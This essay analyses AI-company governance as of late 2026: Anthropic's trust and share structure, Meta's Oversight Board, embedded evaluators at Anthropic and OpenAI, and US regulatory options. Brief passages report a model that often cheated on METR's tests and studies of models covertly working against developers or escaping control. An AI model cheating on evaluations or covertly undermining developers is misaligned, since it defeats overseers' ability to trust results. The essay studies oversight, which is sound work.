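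Turnover among the trustees has been high. Of the first five, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a later trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That makes at least five departures from five seats in about three years, or roughly 0.3 per seat each year. For central bank governors, Cukierman and colleagues treated a rate above 0.2 to 0.25 as a warning sign. The comparison is crude, because trustees have other careers and may leave for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

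Cuéllar's new job is more worrying than the turnover rate. A trustee who hopes to become an executive has a financial reason to please the company, even without owning shares. There is no public evidence that such an incentive affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, but a waiting period before trustees could take jobs at Anthropic would remove the doubt.

Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed in the company's announcement his knowledge of how economies respond to disruption, which she said would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers. In Conti-Brown's terms, she was praising his expertise. His experience of running an institution that politicians wanted to influence may be more useful to the trust, but he has much weaker protection as a trustee than he had at the Federal Reserve, because he depends on his fellow trustees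 to reappoint him every year.

The other two trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed to go public.

### From one director to a majority

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock originally let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors. This was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The gradual increase gave the company time to correct mistakes in an untested design. Anthropic also thought that a young company works best with simple governance, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

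The board later expanded to seven seats, four of which the trust could fill. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority, well ahead of the September 2027 deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gave only a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust had really elected a majority.

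The trust's appointees soon lost their majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, had resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust had the right to choose most of the directors, but its appointees could not outvote the others. The trustees could have restored the majority by filling the seat.

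Those three directors were Narasimhan; Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. They would fit on the board of any large American company. Gordon's history of independent directors suggests that such directors usually push a company towards shareholders' returns. The trustees may have thought that Anthropic's executives would take advice more readily from people who had run large organisations, but a director with this background has no obvious reason to be more cautious about AI than the founders are.

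Anthropic's founding statement requires trustees to have no financial interest in the company, but it places no such requirement on the directors they choose. It notes that companies often pay directors in shares.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and later revised it, including in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share, and trading began on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the banks running the sale chose to buy. At $83 each, the total was worth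 about $93.5 billion.

The sale left Anthropic with five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
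| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The percentages for Class A and Class F apply to general shareholder votes, including elections of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have just under 5% of the total vote. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' voting power, because the single Class F share always carries 50.1%.

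The founders' voting power is much larger than their financial stake. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the sale price. Together they held about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If all did, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of general votes.

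A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would give ordinary investors their best chance of deciding the outcome. The share disappears once the number of founders remaining in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

Class T has no expiry date. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust's directors must hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. The founders therefore can't dilute that majority by adding seats, as Nixon's staff threatened to do at the Fed.

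Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The exemption makes sense where a large owner can look after its own interests. But the trust was created to check Anthropic's managers, and its control of the board has allowed one of them to help nominate directors.

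### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to dismantle but also to be able to correct a failed experiment. According to Morley and colleagues, the original rules provided three ways to change it:

1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors.
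3. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The second method had to end eventually, because trustees who chose most of the directors could have picked people who would agree to whatever the trustees wanted. The third method protected shareholders. The majority it required was to rise as the trust gained power, and reports before the company went public put it at 85%. If that meant 85% of all votes, any group with more than 15% could have saved the trust.

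For years outsiders could not check such figures. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or ever shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. In October 2026 loops found nothing in the charter itself that let shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. Any power to remove the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

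Fortune (2026) described a paper in which a scholar named Fried compared the trust with OpenAI's nonprofit. Fried considered Anthropic's arrangement better but did not think either company had resolved the tension between profit and mission. In June, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust.

Going public shifted the threat to the trust's power from investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Public shareholders, who have at most 49.9% of general votes, can't overrule it alone. Neither can the founders, so the employees' Class E shares matter more than a vote on "limited matters" might suggest.

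This is an improvement if the main danger is investors who want faster growth, because an investment fund that bought every share on sale could not abolish the trust. But a check on managers should be hardest for the managers to remove, and two of the seven founders are Anthropic's chief executive and its president. The Federal Reserve would have a similar problem if its chair and staff could vote to abolish the Senate's power over appointments.

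Anthropic also planned for the possibility of the trust losing its Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, whoever acquired the stock. That protects the mandate's wording but not the independence of the directors who apply it.

### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can actually say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. One way to answer is to trace a hypothetical attempt to remove chief executive Dario Amodei. Suppose he insists on releasing a model that the trustees consider far too dangerous, and that all seven board seats are full.

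The trustees can't dismiss him or stop the release themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Given the limits in the registration statement, it would normally have to do this through directors. The trust elects four directors, and the founders' share normally decides the other three seats, two of which Dario and Daniela Amodei held before the sale. If the directors in those three seats stay loyal to him, all four of the trust's directors have to vote for his removal.

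The trustees can respond by removing the reluctant director and appointing a replacement. If the trust decides by simple majority, this takes the votes of three of the four trustees in office. The new board can then dismiss Amodei as chief executive. He would keep his seat as a director, because the trust can remove only the directors it elects.

His supporters would next turn to the founders. Four of the seven have to agree on how to vote their special share, so the Amodeis need two more. If they get those two and also win the employees' vote, they can overrule the trust. With the trust's majority no longer blocking them, their 50.1% of general votes would be enough to elect a board that would bring him back.

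For the dismissal to last, therefore, at least three trustees and four directors must support it, and either the founders or the employees must refuse to reverse it. OpenAI's experience is discouraging because its employees helped force Altman's return even though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees do have a vote, and they could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, which would put pressure on the directors long before shareholders voted.

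The employees might side with trustees who gave convincing reasons, though, since Amodei says many of them joined because of Anthropic's safety practices. Their vote could also protect the trust. If the founders wanted to abolish it because it was inconvenient, they would have to persuade their own staff, which might be embarrassing. The same rule can protect a reckless chief executive or a responsible trust, depending on what the employees believe. Trustees who planned to dismiss anyone would need to have their evidence ready for the employees on the first day.

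### The trust beside a central bank

The Federal Reserve is the natural comparison because Bernanke has served in both.

| | Federal Reserve | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Jobs, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, chosen by Congress | Responsible AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, chosen by the company |
| Appointment | President nominates governors, Senate confirms | Trustees choose successors after consulting the company |
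| Term | 14 years for a governor | One year, renewable |
| Dismissal | Only for cause, with review by courts | No protection in the founding statement; other trustees decide on renewal |
| Budget | The Fed's own income | Resources that trustees request from the company |
| Information | Its own staff and data | Trustees can ask for it, but the company can withhold some |
| Published reasons | Minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years | No duty to make public filings, according to loops in October 2026 |
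| Override | Congress can change the law | Founders together with employees |

The trust is more independent than the Fed in that no politician has any say in who joins it, but in most other respects it depends more on the institution it is supposed to check. Trustees don't need a large budget to choose directors, but they do need one to judge Anthropic's safety work without relying on Anthropic. Under the 2023 rules, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their task. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the expense is clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit to the trust. These exceptions are sensible, but the trustees, like OpenAI's safety committee, still have to know what to ask for.

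The lack of published reasons matters more for the trust than for a body with a measurable goal, because those reasons would be nearly the only evidence of how well the trustees have done. A yearly account of how they chose directors, what they asked the company for and whether it refused would allow some scrutiny, and it could leave out details that would help a thief or an attacker.

The comparison also fails more basically, because the Fed makes decisions itself, whereas the trust chooses other people to make them. Appointees don't always behave as expected, as Truman found with Martin. The trustees can correct a bad choice more easily than Truman could, since they can remove a director, but they first have to notice that the choice was bad.

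### How much the trust is likely to change

The best argument for the trust is that Bernanke and the other members don't get richer when Anthropic releases a model. A founder with $20 billion in shares may be sincere about safety and still be too ready to believe that a profitable model is safe.

According to loops, Anthropic also has to notify the trustees before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. The notice doesn't let the trustees veto the decision, but it gives them a chance to alert the directors. If Anthropic planned to hand its best model to a buyer with poor security, the board could stop the deal before someone copied the model and it became impossible to take back. Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval if the company relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify a risk.

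The trust has reportedly also influenced one limited rollout of a model. If so, trustees can influence the company through advice alone, without changing the board. But this is only one case, and executives who already favoured a cautious release may have welcomed the support.

Critics reply that the trustees know too little about the technology. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, had founded an AI alignment research organisation, but he has left the trust and now sits on OpenAI's board. None of the four trustees in October 2026 was mainly known for work on AI safety. Stubbs can probably judge scientific evidence about a model better than most people, and Fontaine knows about national security, which Anthropic also wants the trust to consider. Even so, the trust may have to decide whether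 Anthropic's safety experts are wrong, so it should include someone who has done safety work, who could take the empty seat.

Another reason for doubt is that the trust has had no known public clash with the company. The founders and trustees may agree on most things. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees for their understanding of AI's risks, and the company never expected them to intervene in ordinary business. The trustees and the company may also settle disagreements in private.

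Lohmann's model suggests that trustees who know the founders and employees can overrule them may avoid any appointment or demand that would provoke a fight. The central banker in the model behaves similarly, giving way just enough to avoid an override. Outsiders would see no conflict whether or not the trustees were holding back. A single refusal by the trust that the founders disliked but accepted would be better evidence of its independence than years without conflict.

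The opposite problem may appear later. Once too few founders remain, the Class F share will disappear and the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Investors will find it hard to challenge a board whose majority they can't elect, and the trustees who elect that majority will have been choosing their own successors for years. If AI is by then as powerful as Anthropic expects, a few trustees whom no voter or legislature chose will have more influence over it than many governments do.

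## Independent review from outside a company

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee get most of their information from their own company's staff. Outside reviewers could help, but people use "oversight" for three different powers: to see what happens inside a company, to publish the findings, and to stop the company from going ahead with its plans.

An outside reviewer needs to see a company's test results and have the power to publish them or stop a release. Suppose the tests show that a new model would help criminals break into hospital computers. A reviewer who sees the results but has neither power can only complain to the people who ran the tests. Without the results, a reviewer who can publish has little to add to the company's own announcement, and one who can stop a release won't know to stop this one.

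A review is strictly independent only if the company did not choose the reviewers, can't dismiss them and doesn't reward them for reaching a particular conclusion. Among private arrangements, the Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, probably comes closest to meeting these conditions.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Board in 2019 after years of complaints about which posts it removed and which it left up. Users who disagree with Meta about a post can appeal to the Board, which picks a small number of cases. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

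Members of Meta's Oversight Board have some of the protections that central bankers have. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board's work and committed another $150 million in 2022. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees who manage the money can remove a member for breaking a code of conduct but not for a ruling. Meta therefore can't punish members by stopping their pay. But unlike the Fed, the Board has no income of its own, so it depends on Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

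*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure treats a partly adopted suggestion about wording the same as a major policy change. The Board also rules on a very small share of the appeals it receives, which numbered more than a million in 2022 alone.

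A case from Cambodia shows the limits of the Board's power. In a Facebook video in January 2023, Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down when the Board ordered it to, but refused the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

The Board's access to information is also limited, because it relies on Meta to answer its questions. In 2021 leaked documents showed the extent of a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment, and the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about it.

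Meta has since made its largest changes to content policy without waiting for advice. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily. In March 2026 the Board warned that Meta could put human rights at risk by extending worldwide the user-written notes that had replaced the American fact-checkers.

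Yoshino and Lemos urge AI companies to set up similar bodies, with irrevocable funding, staggered terms, removal only for cause and published reasons. They also want these bodies to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, as the Oversight Board does with international human rights law. These are sensible protections, and Anthropic's trust lacks several of them. But human rights law, despite its long history of cases on speech, offers little guidance on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

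Meta also loses very little by restoring or deleting one post among billions. Holding back a new AI model could cost a company billions of dollars, so Meta's obedience over posts is weak evidence that an AI company would obey a similar body over a release. Mistakes about posts are usually reversible because the Board can restore a post months later, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it.

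### DeepMind's attempts

The founders of DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, got Google to promise an ethics board when they sold it the company in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had already sold their shares, so Google had little reason to give up control it had paid for.

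DeepMind also invited nine outsiders to review its work with hospitals, and they published critical reports in 2017 and 2018. The panel could examine the work and publish its findings, but it had no protection against a reorganisation and ended after Google absorbed the health team.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request (METR 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

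The test was also inconclusive because the model often cheated. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. If it counted the cheating as success, that task length rose to more than 270 hours, beyond what the test can reliably measure.

Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Safety also depends heavily on how a company monitors the models its own staff use, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model.

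In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at the company, and that Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners.

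A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work.

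Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that judgement, since it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
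| Payment | None for its autumn assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The last restriction in the table is serious because OpenAI's unreleased models are likely to include its most capable ones. But OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's findings in full. The committee can stop a release and has few staff of its own, so a full private report to it could do more than a public report that omits the important findings. Anthropic's trustees would benefit from the same arrangement.

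If an engineer tells Apollo Research that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

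### What the first assessment revealed

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so most of the work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

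In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

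Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The public also has an interest in withholding such details, since a report that helped every company speed up would defeat the slowdown Amodei wants. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any good evidence on this subject, and Anthropic both benefits from the secrecy and decides how far it extends.

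The problem may grow as evaluators see more. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in a few places, which it marked. By November, METR had looked more closely at one company and could share less of the important information.

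Even so, METR's access let the public learn something it could not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

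METR also disagreed with Anthropic in print. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not have to act on the review.

In September, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that it was not, because METR was too small, too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is funded by donations, as it explains, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it does need Anthropic's permission to see anything, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company because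 it would have little to evaluate without access.

Gyges is right that METR can't restrain a company that is determined to ignore it. But the November reports suggest he was too dismissive of its independence, since METR published an unwelcome judgement while its staff were still working on site at Anthropic. A harder test of that independence will come when METR thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic wants to sell it.

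Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator has to rely on judgement. This would be true even of a perfectly independent evaluator. An accountant, by contrast, can compare a company's books with settled rules. Other experts can improve the evaluator's judgement only if they see the evidence, so heavy redaction does more harm here than in an ordinary audit, where readers mainly need to know whether the company passed.

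### The likeness to bank examiners

American bank examiners and AI evaluators have nearly opposite powers. Examiners from the Fed and other agencies work inside the largest banks, and the banks can't choose them or send them away. The law entitles examiners to look at all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to change. But examiners must keep nearly everything they learn secret. METR, an AI evaluator, can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decides what METR sees and what to do about those conclusions.

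Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn in *The Digital Gorilla* that analogies with older industries show part of the problem of governing AI but hide the rest. Comparing METR with bank examiners shows the value of working inside a company but hides that examiners have legal authority, which METR lacks.

Secrecy is also better justified in banking, because a public warning about a weak bank could start the run that destroys it. Publicly warning about a model may lower the company's share price, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous unless the warning explains how to misuse or steal it.

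Legal powers have not made bank examiners reliable. In 2012, when traders in London lost JPMorgan Chase about $6 billion, about 110 examiners were working inside the bank, according to The New York Times. In 2009, David Beim, a finance professor, studied the New York Fed's culture for its president and found examiners reluctant to challenge the banks or their own superiors. One supervisor told Beim he had seen regulatory capture set in within his first three weeks on the job.

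Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank saw much of the danger but did too little about it. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Fed's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks. Supervisors began preparing an informal enforcement action over some of the bank's weaknesses in the summer of 2022 but never completed it. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that a change in policy some years earlier had put them under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

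These failures are easier to see than the failures that examiners prevented. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Those that received more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. So examination seems to help on average, even though it can fail badly.

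Banking law also requires a senior examiner to wait a year before taking a job with a bank he or she has recently supervised. AI companies could copy this rule at once, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include a cooling-off period.

### What governments can see and stop

Only a government can give reviewers a right of entry that the company can't withdraw. Anthropic seems to accept this, at least in part, since it plans to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

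In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large frontier AI developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the law requires these audits, a company can't cancel them to avoid a bad result. But compulsory audits fail if the auditor is afraid of losing a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors, and AI auditors may need a similar board.

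In early December, Congress was considering three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors much more accurate.

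A rule that requires approval makes the company prove that a model is safe, so unclear evidence usually delays the release. If a regulator instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, the company could release it while the experts argued. Delay protects outsiders but may also hold back a useful medical tool. For dangers that arise before a release, as at Hugging Face, inspectors inside the company matter more than a licence at the end.

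The American government already has some power over model releases, although no law was written for that purpose. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

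| | See | Publish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | What Meta tells it about a case | Yes, with reasons | Single posts |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Yes, after redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreed models and records | Yes, after redactions | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Reports it asks for | Little so far | Releases and development |
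| American bank examiners | All of a bank's affairs | Almost nothing | Yes, through their agencies |
| US government before a release | Models that companies share | Little so far | Yes, in practice |

Under current American practice, a company can't easily tell whether officials held back its model because the model was dangerous or because they disliked the company. No public evidence establishes that President Trump's dispute with Anthropic over military and surveillance uses influenced the Commerce Department in June, but without published reasons, outsiders can't rule it out.

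### Why an insulated American regulator is hard to create

Since the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress can no longer count on the courts to uphold the obvious remedy, a law creating an AI commission whose members the president can't dismiss over a policy disagreement. The Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission because of the kinds of work the agency does, and an AI regulator would do the same kinds of work if it wrote binding safety rules, enforced them and took companies to court. Congress could still give commissioners long, staggered terms, but a president could dismiss them before those terms ended. The three proposals in Congress don't try to avoid presidential control, since they rely on the Commerce Department, which already answers to the president.

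Giving the job to the Fed would not solve the problem, because the Court's exception rests on the Fed's role in monetary policy, and unrelated work could weaken the Fed's own protection.

But the three powers need not belong to one body. The Government Accountability Office, which audited the Reserve Banks in 2011, works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term that the president can't cut short. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so an AI inspectorate set up the same way could not block a model. Congress could still give it a legal right to enter AI companies, examine their records and report what it found. A department under the president would keep the power to block models, and would have to explain its reasons in public if it ignored the inspectors.

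A state may still protect its own regulator if its constitution allows, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's power under the federal constitution. Congress could override a state law that did so, but none of the three proposals before it would displace stronger state rules.

### Whether to have one

The best argument for insulating a regulator from the president is the commitment problem. The benefits of a looser safety rule, such as investment and popular new products, arrive quickly, while the harm may take years to appear or fall in another president's term. Companies that expect the next administration to drop a rule will also put less effort into complying. Insulation also makes it harder for presidents to use the regulator against companies that have annoyed them, and for well-connected companies to escape it.

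However, an AI regulator would meet few of Tucker's conditions, for much the same reasons as a company's trustees. It would have no measurable target and would have to make contested choices about values. Most of its experts would come from a small field where people know one another and often move between companies, so protecting them from politicians could leave them closer to the industry. Voters would have few ways to correct the experts' mistakes.

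These objections apply mainly to the power to block a model. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its private report matches its public one, requires far fewer value judgments. Presidents and companies both have reasons to hide the answers, and elected officials can still decide how to respond to a published finding. A country therefore has good reason to insulate inspectors strongly, even if it leaves the decision to block a model to politicians.

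An official who can block an AI model should have to publish reasons, and courts should be able to review them quickly. A president could still make a bad decision about AI, but would have to make it openly and against the inspectors' published evidence.
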